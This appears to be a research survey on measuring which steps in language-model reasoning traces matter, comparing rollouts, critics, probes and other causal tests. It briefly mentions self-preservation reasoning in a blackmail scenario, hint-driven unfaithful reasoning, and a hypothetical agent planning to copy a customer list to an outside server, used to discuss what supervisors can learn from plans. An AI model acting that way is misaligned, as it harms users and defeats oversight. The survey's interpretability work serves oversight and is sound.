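Du and colleagues tested judges and critics on responses from the smallest of their Qwen3 models, mostly with thinking mode off. The judges were four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Each received the problem, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and rated the step's advantage from −1 to 1, meaning how much the step changed the chance of reaching the response's own final answer. The critics started from the same four models and were trained on rollouts to predict the chance of that final answer after each step. A step's advantage was the prediction after it minus the prediction before it.

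Only 1.8% of the test steps were consequential, so a judge that called every step unimportant would be right 98.2% of the time. Because accuracy is not a useful measure here, Du and colleagues ranked the steps by predicted importance and computed the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of selected steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps that are selected. Selecting more steps from the top of the ranking raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area summarizes precision across all levels of recall, and is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.02 for a random one.

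Suppose 2 steps out of 100 are consequential, and a critic ranks them 1st and 10th. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/10 at rank 10. The average of these, 0.60, is a standard estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. If the critic ranked the two steps 2nd and 20th, the estimate would be 0.30, and if it ranked them 10th and 40th, 0.075.

Even a perfect predictor of the true advantages would score below 1, because the labels are estimated from a limited number of rollouts and so contain errors. To set a realistic target, Du and colleagues split the rollouts into two halves and used the advantages from one half to predict the labels from the other. This gave an area of about 0.6, which they call the noise ceiling. A critic could exceed this ceiling if its predictions were less noisy than advantages estimated from 25 rollouts per prefix. On traces from the 8-billion-parameter model,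 the largest critics did exceed the ceiling for precision with their most confident predictions about wrong answers (63–64% against 57%).

The best judge reached an area of 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. Critics reached 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with a wrong answer (roughly half the ceiling), but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with a right answer (10% to 20% of the ceiling).

The judges' results depended heavily on how they were asked. When they estimated the probability of the final answer before and after each step, the differences between their estimates were no better than chance at any model size. Small errors in two estimates can easily be larger than the difference between them. Asking for the advantage directly worked better, with scores rising from 0.021 for the smallest judge to 0.065 for the best. A stronger judge might narrow the gap further.

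Larger critics, by contrast, were hardly better than the smallest one. Du and colleagues suggest that the text of a correct response may contain little usable information about which steps mattered. They also point out that in wrong responses, the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer. A critic could score well by flagging that easily recognized step without finding where the reasoning went wrong. The results for correctness-based advantage fit this explanation. Relative to chance, critics did at least as well there on right answers as on wrong ones, although their overall scores were much lower (0.028 to 0.092). Rescoring the critics without final-answer steps would show how much this shortcut helps them.

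Critics also did poorly on the long traces where they would save the most rollouts. With thinking mode on, they reached an area of 0.037 to 0.066, compared with a ceiling of about 0.3.

### Probes for removable steps

Probes seem far more successful. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* trained them to recognize which steps can be removed from a trace without losing the correct answer. Across five reasoning models, the probes classified at least 80% of steps correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, classified at most 60% correctly, on a test where guessing gives 50%.

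To create the labels, the researchers removed steps and forced an answer from what was left. A removal was acceptable only if at least four of five sampled answers were correct and the shortened text remained reasonably probable under the model. They first removed all the steps that had little influence on the answer according to a gradient-based measure, and labeled these removable. They then tried to remove the others one at a time, and labeled the steps they had to keep as important. They considered the steps removed in this second round intermediate and left them unlabeled. This excluded about 40% to 53% of the steps, probably including many of the hardest to classify.

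Since the labels depended on gradients from inside the model, the probes might have learned something about the gradients instead of the steps. To check this, the researchers removed steps in random order and trained new probes on the resulting labels. Accuracy was still 75% to 83%, so the gradients do not explain the result.

The comparison with Gemini is less convincing. The probes were trained on thousands of labeled steps, while Gemini was given no examples. Gemini's prompt also defined a sentence as essential if some later sentence would lose its logical basis without it. But the experimenters could remove that later sentence too, so a sentence that meets this definition may still count as removable. ModernBERT, a smaller text model trained on the same labels, is a fairer comparison. It did better than Gemini but worse than the probes.

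Two choices may have raised the probes' accuracy. The researchers split the labeled steps at random into training and test sets, apparently without keeping steps from the same trace together. A probe could then learn that a trace has many removable steps and apply this to that trace's test steps. They also reported each probe's best test accuracy over 30 rounds of training. Even probes using activations from a network with random weights scored above chance, which suggests that some of the signal depends little on what the model has learned.

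A model computes its activations from the text, and probes worked about as well on the activations of a *different* model that had only read the trace, so their success doesn't show that activations contain information about importance that the text lacks. Du and colleagues' critics also make their predictions from a language model's final activations. The large gap between the two studies' results therefore probably has more to do with what they tried to predict than with access to activations. Because the probes' input ends with the step itself, they could be used while a model is still writing, whereas Du and colleagues' critics received the complete response.

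In *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, researchers trained probes to predict the importance scores that resampling gives. In the abstract, they call the probes' accuracy "reliable" without giving a figure. They also argue that the probes' success suggests the scores reflect real properties of the model's computation, not artifacts of the measurement. That follows only if simpler explanations fail. A probe could do well just by recognizing that a sentence comes early or states a plan, since Bogdan and colleagues found high scores for plans. The researchers did test such explanations for removability, and found that surface features such as a sentence's position, length and type predicted the labels substantially worse than the activations did.

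### Probes for the step where a trace fails

Subhnil and colleagues gave probes a different task, which was to find the step at which a wrong trace becomes unrecoverable. They compared the probes with a rule that uses only the length of the trace. For a trace with $L$ steps, the rule picks step

$$t=\operatorname{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big),$$

where $f$ is a single fraction fitted on other problems. Such a crude rule can work because traces usually become unrecoverable late. The median was 70% of the way through for the 4-billion-parameter model and 75% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

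No single probe beat the rule. On 2,289 traces from the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, against 46.9% for the rule. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. On the larger model, the only type of probe tested scored 42.9% at best, against 50.3% for the rule. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points on the smaller model, but only under one of two training settings.

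These results don't show that the activations lack the information. The labels were noisy because they came from as few as four rollouts per prefix, and the researchers think this noise is the main obstacle. In about half of the traces, they had also mistakenly saved activations from an earlier step instead of the final one.

Probes were better at detecting wrong answers, but only slightly better than a classifier using eleven simple text features. A randomly chosen correct trace got a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one 81% of the time with the probe and 77% to 78% with the text features. On the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the traces that became unrecoverable partway through as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the wrong traces that stayed recoverable. Someone who ran rollouts only on the traces this probe rated as more likely wrong would therefore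 miss most of those with a decisive failure.

### Why the scores are not comparable

The accuracy of 80% isn't directly comparable to the area of 0.10 because it comes from a test set where half the steps are important. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 80% of important steps and 80% of unimportant ones. On a balanced test set, 80% of the steps it flags would be important. Among 1,000 steps of which 18 are important, it would flag about 14 of the 18 and 196 others, so less than 7% of its flags would be correct.

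| Predictor | What it predicts | How common this is in the test | Result | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics, wrong answers | Advantage beyond 0.1 in either direction | About 2% of steps | Area of 0.28–0.30 | About 0.02 |
| Critics, right answers | Advantage beyond 0.1 in either direction | About 2% of steps | Area of 0.065–0.10 | About 0.02 |
| Removability probes | Whether the answer survives without the step | 50% of steps | 80–84% accuracy | 50% |
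| Failure probes, smaller model | Where the trace becomes unrecoverable | One step per trace | 46.3% within two steps | 46.9% |

The targets can also give different results for the same step. Sentence 13 of the trace about 66666, which proposed the conversion to decimal, had the highest counterfactual importance. If an experimenter deleted only that sentence, the calculation would still be there and the model could probably read off the answer, in which case the sentence would count as removable. Conversely, a line of arithmetic that the model was certain to write has zero resampling importance, but the answer may depend on the number it contains. A perfect predictor of removability could therefore be a poor predictor of resampling importance or advantage.

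Other probes predict something easier. *Drop the Act* (2026) trained probes on forced answers to detect steps written after the model has settled on its answer. On four kinds of task, the probes scored such a step above one written before that point 92% to 99% of the time. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used similar predictions to stop models early, which shortened their reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of performance. These predictions can save tokens, but they don't identify the step that settled the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* used probes to predict whether a model would bypass an error inserted into its reasoning. On balanced data, they were 13 to 29 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common outcome.

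### Making the model unlearn a step

A prediction is only as good as its labels, and Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, propose a way to obtain labels without rollouts. They change the model's parameters instead of its text:

1. Cut the trace just before the step and force the model to answer.
2. Train a copy of the model to be less likely to write the step at that point. A second training term keeps the copy's predictions on other traces close to the original's.
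3. Give the copy the same prefix and measure how much its confidence in the same answer has changed.

If $h_n$ is the prefix before step $n$ and $a_n$ is the forced answer, the step's credit is

$$c_n=\big|\,\ell_{\text{original}}(a_n\mid h_n)-\ell_{\text{copy}}(a_n\mid h_n)\,\big|,$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The step itself appears in neither input. The method therefore rests on strong assumptions. By the end of the prefix, the model must already have an internal forecast of the next step and the later reasoning, and this forecast must influence its provisional answer. Making the step less likely must also suppress the computation behind it without disturbing much else.

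Li and colleagues found that unlearning a high-credit step changed the model's sampled answers more often than unlearning a low-credit one. Accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was similar in both cases, so the difference does not seem to come from general damage to the model. In 50 correct traces, deleting low-credit steps preserved accuracy better than deleting the steps ranked lowest by attention or by the model's uncertainty, especially when many steps were deleted. None of these tests compared the credit with rollout results.

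A sentence's credit could differ greatly from its importance as measured by rollouts. Just before sentence 13 of the trace about 66666, the provisional answer was 20. The credit for sentence 13 would measure how much unlearning its proposal changes the model's confidence in 20, whereas rollouts measure how much the proposal raises the chance of reaching 19. Like the KL divergence, the credit has no sign.

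The method also takes a lot of computation, since every step needs its own training run. Li and colleagues therefore scored 1,000 correct traces per model once, labeled the top 40% of steps as important, and trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model to predict the labels. They used its predictions in reinforcement learning to discourage unnecessary steps. For a model with 7 billion parameters, average response length on six sets of mathematics problems fell by 62%, and accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.9%. However, an earlier method that penalizes length without scoring steps reached 73.7%, with responses about 70% longer than theirs. The step scores may have helped to shorten the responses, but they contributed little to the gain in accuracy.

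The deletion method of Wei and colleagues needs less compute, because the number of passes through the model grows only in proportion to the number of units. But it keeps the later text fixed, so it cannot show what the model would have written instead.

### Choosing where to spend rollouts

At present, the best use of a predictor that takes little compute is to choose which steps to test with rollouts. Suppose an experimenter has 10,000 steps from responses with wrong answers, and 200 of those steps are consequential. When the stronger critic models from Du and colleagues selected the top 0.5% of steps, 55% to 60% of them were consequential. At that rate, about 28 of the experimenter's top 50 steps would be consequential. Testing those 50 steps with 100 rollouts on each side takes 10,000 rollouts, compared with about a million for mapping all 10,000 steps.

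This is an efficient way to find examples of consequential steps, but it misses about 172 of the 200. For responses with right answers, only 8% to 16% of the selected steps were consequential, or four to eight out of 50. A random selection of 50 would contain about one.

A predictor can't yet show that the steps it doesn't select are unimportant. The experimenter could test some of them as a check, but in this example a random sample of 100 would contain only one or two consequential steps, too few for a good estimate of how many the critic missed. Finding out how common consequential steps are, or which types of step matter most, still requires rollouts from steps the predictor didn't select.

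Rollouts are also necessary when the model or the task changes. Most of these predictors were trained on mathematics, where important steps may look different from those in other fields. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* found that in legal reasoning, the most important sentences tended to be recalled facts rather than plans, and attention was only weakly related to importance. A critic trained on mathematics might select the wrong kind of sentence there, and only new rollouts would reveal the mistake.

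## Does a low score mean that a step is decorative?

Most steps in an importance map usually score close to zero. A low score can mean that a step is decorative, which is what researchers call a step that looks useful but has little causal effect on the outcome. There are at least four other explanations for a low score, and each needs a different test.

| Why the score is low | Further test | Result that supports this explanation |
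|---|---|---|
| The model ignored the step | Change what the step states and let the model continue | The later text and the outcome stay the same |
| The model would have written it anyway | Read the resampled replacements | Most are near-copies, and the few that differ lead elsewhere |
| The same information is elsewhere | Alter the other copies too | The step now affects the outcome |
| The answer was already settled | Force an answer just before the step, and sample rollouts from there | Both nearly always give the final answer |
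| There were too few rollouts | Sample new rollouts on both sides | An effect appears |

A low score can have several explanations at once. For example, a line that repeats an earlier result is redundant, and it often comes after the answer is settled.

Sample size is the easiest factor to check. With 100 rollouts on each side of a step, a measured difference of zero is still consistent with a true effect of up to 14 percentage points. Lowering that limit to five points takes about 770 rollouts on each side, far more than published maps use.

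Duplicated information is harder to rule out. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which tests reasoning by removing steps, acknowledges that if a model had several working routes to an answer, its reasoning would look decorative under this test. Removing one route leaves the others, just as removing one of the two redundant checks in an agent's plan leaves the other.

The self-preservation sentences in the blackmail scenario are among the better candidates for decorative text, because their scores stayed low even when Macar and colleagues kept the idea out of the rest of the trace.

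### Testing whether the model uses a step's content

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* put an error into one step of a correct trace, cut the trace there and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. For Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, the results depended heavily on the task:

| Test set | Normal accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
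|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Only the last column, the share of continuations that followed the error, is reliable. A language model sorted the continuations, and rewording its instructions changed the share of recovered cases labeled as ignoring the error from 4% to 89%. The share that followed the error did not depend on the wording, and two human annotators agreed on every case when they separated those continuations from the rest.

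Even the same kind of error has a larger effect on harder tasks. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but in 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern with rollouts. Responses to the hardest competition problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while responses to easier problems did so less often. Low scores on an easy task may therefore reflect the task more than the model's habits.

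A model that ignores a wrong step might still have used the correct one. In school mathematics, the model can easily redo a sum that looks wrong, but the correct sum may have saved it that work.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether a model uses a step, while leaving the step's text unchanged. They gave Qwen3-4B chains of two to six lookups among made-up words and told it to write down each intermediate result. They then changed one fact in a copy of the prompt, so that one step named a different word, and recorded the model's activations at that step. They inserted these activations into the original run at the same step. If the model used the step, its answer should change to the one the altered fact implies.

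This happened in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they inserted the same activations at random places. Editing the text of the same steps changed the answer in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its written steps. But when they inserted activations for the altered fact itself, which the model needs, the answer changed in only 83% of cases. So some of the gap between 76.9% and 88.2% may exist because the insertion doesn't transfer everything the model uses.

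Resampling would probably give most of these steps a score near zero. The model solved about 90% of the tasks in the required format, so it would usually write the same lookup again.

The figure for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was lower, and fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret this as written reasoning turning into narration when the task gets too hard. However, the text-editing score also fell, to below 50%. The weaker model may have used the changed word and then made a mistake in one of the remaining lookups, which the test counts as a failure to use the step.

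### The True-Thinking Score

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, proposes a score that can detect some steps whose information is duplicated elsewhere. To test a step, the researchers raise or lower its numbers by one, two or three, cut the trace there and make the model answer at once. They record how confident the model is in the answer it gave with the complete trace. They do this once with the earlier text intact and once with its numbers altered too. If a step contains no numbers, they delete it instead.

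Let $C$ be the earlier text, $s$ the step, $C'$ and $s'$ their altered versions, and $y^*$ the answer from the complete trace. The True-Thinking Score is

$$\text{TTS}(s)=\tfrac12\Big(\big|p(y^*\mid C,s)-p(y^*\mid C,s')\big|+\big|p(y^*\mid C',s)-p(y^*\mid C',s')\big|\Big).$$

The first difference measures whether the model needs the step when the earlier text is intact, and the second measures whether the step can support the answer when that text is unreliable.

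Suppose a step repeats a result that the trace has already derived. With the earlier text intact, altering the step lowers the model's confidence only from 95% to 93%. With the earlier numbers also altered, it lowers confidence from 60% to 10%. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.26, whereas a test with intact text alone would have given 0.02.

The researchers treat a score of 0.005 or less as a sign that a step is decorative. On MATH problems, over 30% of the steps written by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those written by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B scored that low. For a 7-billion-parameter model on harder competition problems, the average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

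A score near zero still doesn't prove that the model ignored the original step. In one example, the model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks the result. The alteration turns a 1 into a 4 and changes several exponents, so the check no longer makes sense. The model's confidence hardly changes, perhaps because it disregards checks, or because it detects the error and already has an answer.

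The researchers also tested whether they could make a model use a check that it had disregarded. In the cases they chose, the earlier text contained errors and the model gave a wrong answer despite a correct check. Adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations at the check corrected up to about 51% of these answers. So in many cases the information in the check was usable, even though the model had not acted on it.

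### What an immediate answer misses

Resampling lets the model finish its reasoning after the step, while the True-Thinking Score requires the model to answer immediately. The score needs no rollouts, because researchers can read the model's confidence directly. It can also be high for a line of arithmetic that the model was certain to write, even though that line has zero resampling importance.

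Like other scores based on forced answers, the True-Thinking Score can miss steps whose effects come later. The decisive sentence 13 of the trace about 66666 would probably score near zero, because the model's confidence in the answer 19 would be almost zero at that point whether or not the sentence was intact. Early steps often come before the model has any basis for the final answer, which may help explain why later steps score higher on average in the study.

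The pruning test has a similar limitation. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring steps from finished traces on MATH and had Nemotron3-Super-120B, a model from Nvidia, answer from what was left. Accuracy stayed nearly the same with up to half the steps gone, but fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps first. The model could do without the low-scoring half once the rest of the trace existed, but the rest may include results that the model found by following a plan in the deleted half.

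A training experiment comes closer to testing whether the model can do without such steps from the start. The researchers trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. On new MATH problems, its accuracy stayed at 88%, while average reasoning length fell from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper reports this as a 66% reduction, but a fall from 732 to 488 is 33%. The trained model learned to reach the answers with less text, but the original model may still have needed the low-scoring steps.

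### Text written after the answer is settled

A step can also score low because it comes too late to change anything. Scalena and colleagues looked for the point where this begins by cutting each trace after every sentence, forcing an answer and recording the model's confidence. They place the "commitment boundary" at the sentence with the largest rise in confidence.

They applied this to three models on mathematics, logic and science questions. In the traces of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so there was usually one clear jump. That jump came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning, depending on the test set. In Google's gemma-4-26B, it came after only 13% to 23%. These figures exclude traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5.

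A reader cannot locate the boundary from the wording of a trace, because sentences that open with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after it as before it. Scalena and colleagues describe the text after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

To test this, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they cut the trace at the boundary and altered 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in only 61%. The comparison is uneven because the model still had the intact text before the boundary in the first condition, but had no intact copy of the reasoning in the second. When they altered half of the numbers after the boundary, 28% of the answers changed, so the model was not simply ignoring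 that text.

A model can also give the right answer when forced to answer early, yet still go wrong if it keeps reasoning. In the trace about 66666, an answer forced after sentence 41 would probably have been correct, but some rollouts started between there and sentence 73 still went wrong. Conversely, nearly all rollouts may succeed from a point long before the model could answer correctly if forced.

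Scalena and colleagues caution against calling the later text useless. Their measurements cover only the forced answer, and the text may still help the model judge its confidence or respond to a follow-up question. They did not test agents that use tools, which may not produce a single final answer.

### A bias that no single step reveals

Every step in a passage can score low even when the passage as a whole determines the outcome. In an experiment with 40 hinted questions, for example, Macar and colleagues transplanted progressively more of a hinted trace into a prompt without the hint, and the share of hinted answers usually rose gradually.

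The hint was a remark that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. The experiment used questions on which this remark made a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model give that answer at least ten percentage points more often. The second prompt left the remark out, so only the transplanted text could carry its influence.

A follow-up, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, reports the size of the change for 28 of the questions. The original model chose the hinted answer 30% of the time with no transplanted text and 99% of the time with the whole trace. If that rise were spread evenly over 25 sentences, each would add less than three percentage points. No sentence would then count as consequential at a threshold of 0.1, and 100 rollouts per sentence could not reliably detect effects that small.

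Leaving the hint in the prompt would hide the effect even more, as in Du and colleagues' experiment with an expert's opinion. Transplanting those responses into a prompt without the opinion would test whether the written reasoning could still lead to the same verdict.

Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. In their view, the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. A map of a hinted trace can't show where the model left out a doubt, because it scores only the steps that the model wrote.

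Correct reasoning also produces a gradual rise. The follow-up transplanted the 14-billion-parameter model's traces into two smaller models, and correct reasoning had about as much influence as hinted reasoning. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, hinted traces raised the share of the hinted answer by 63 points, and correct traces raised the share of the correct answer by 57. In Qwen3-1.7B, both increases were about 47 points. Isolating what the hint adds at each sentence would require comparing hinted traces with traces that reach the same wrong answer without a hint.

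The follow-up also found that the 47 entries in the original data contained only 38 different questions, so the evidence for the gradual pattern comes from fewer independent cases than it seems.

### Why the methods rank different steps highest

The methods disagree about which kinds of step matter most, even when they all study mathematics:

| Method | Highest scores | What produces a high score |
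|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual importance | Plans and expressions of doubt | The step leads to different answers than its alternatives |
| Forced-answer importance | Computations | The step changes the answer the model can give at once |
| Share of steps with a large self-advantage, correct answers, thinking off | Expressions of doubt and self-checks | The step makes the final answer much more or less likely |
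| The same measure, thinking on | Computations and expressions of doubt | As above |
| True-Thinking Score | Later steps, on average | The model uses the step's numbers in an immediate answer |

Plans tend to score well when the model has time to carry them out and the score ignores replacements that repeat them.

Computations have the highest forced-answer importance in the study by Bogdan and colleagues, yet they make up most of the low-scoring steps in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, which also forces an immediate answer. Both results can be true. Computations are so common in mathematical reasoning that they could make up most of the low-scoring steps even if they were no more likely than other steps to score low, and a few decisive calculations can raise the average for the whole category. To find out whether computations are more likely than plans or checks to score low, one would need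 to compare the share of each that does.

Results are least consistent for self-checks. Bogdan and colleagues found that they had low counterfactual importance on average, but Du and colleagues found that they ranked near the top when the model answered correctly with thinking mode off. A check can change the outcome only if it finds an error, so the ranking depends on how often the checks in a sample find errors. Du and colleagues' result is less certain because the model wrote few checks with thinking mode off. It may also have written them mainly when something looked wrong.

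A check can get a low score in a single run and still matter across many runs. Suppose an agent makes a calculation error in one run out of ten, and a later check always catches it. In the other nine runs, the check has no effect on the outcome, so it would score zero in any of them. But removing it from every run would lower the success rate by ten percentage points.

### What a map can tell the reader of a plan

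If a plan sentence has a low resampling score over enough rollouts, we can conclude that the model's usual alternatives at that point would have led to much the same outcome, but not that the sentence falsely describes what the model is going to do.

Suppose an agent writes a plan to copy a customer list to an outside server in 99% of runs, and it copies the list in those runs and no others. The plan sentence has an advantage of only 0.01 toward copying the list, because the agent was already almost certain to write it. A supervisor can still learn from this sentence that the agent will copy the list, so someone who reads only the high-scoring steps would miss the most important sentence in the trace.

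A low leave-one-out score for an instruction in a given plan also needs a second check, because the agent may have ignored the instruction or may do the same thing without it. An experimenter can replace the instruction with a different but equally plausible one, such as an instruction to run a different set of tests. If the agent's actions change to match, the agent does follow that part of the plan, and the original instruction scored low for some other reason, such as the agent doing the same thing by default.

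When every step scores low, the reasoning may still have influenced the outcome. Comparing the outcome at the start and end of longer passages can help show whether it did. If the outcome changes over a passage, many small steps may have combined to change it. If the outcome was nearly certain from the start, it may come from the prompt or the model's training, and the experimenter has to vary the prompt to find out which.
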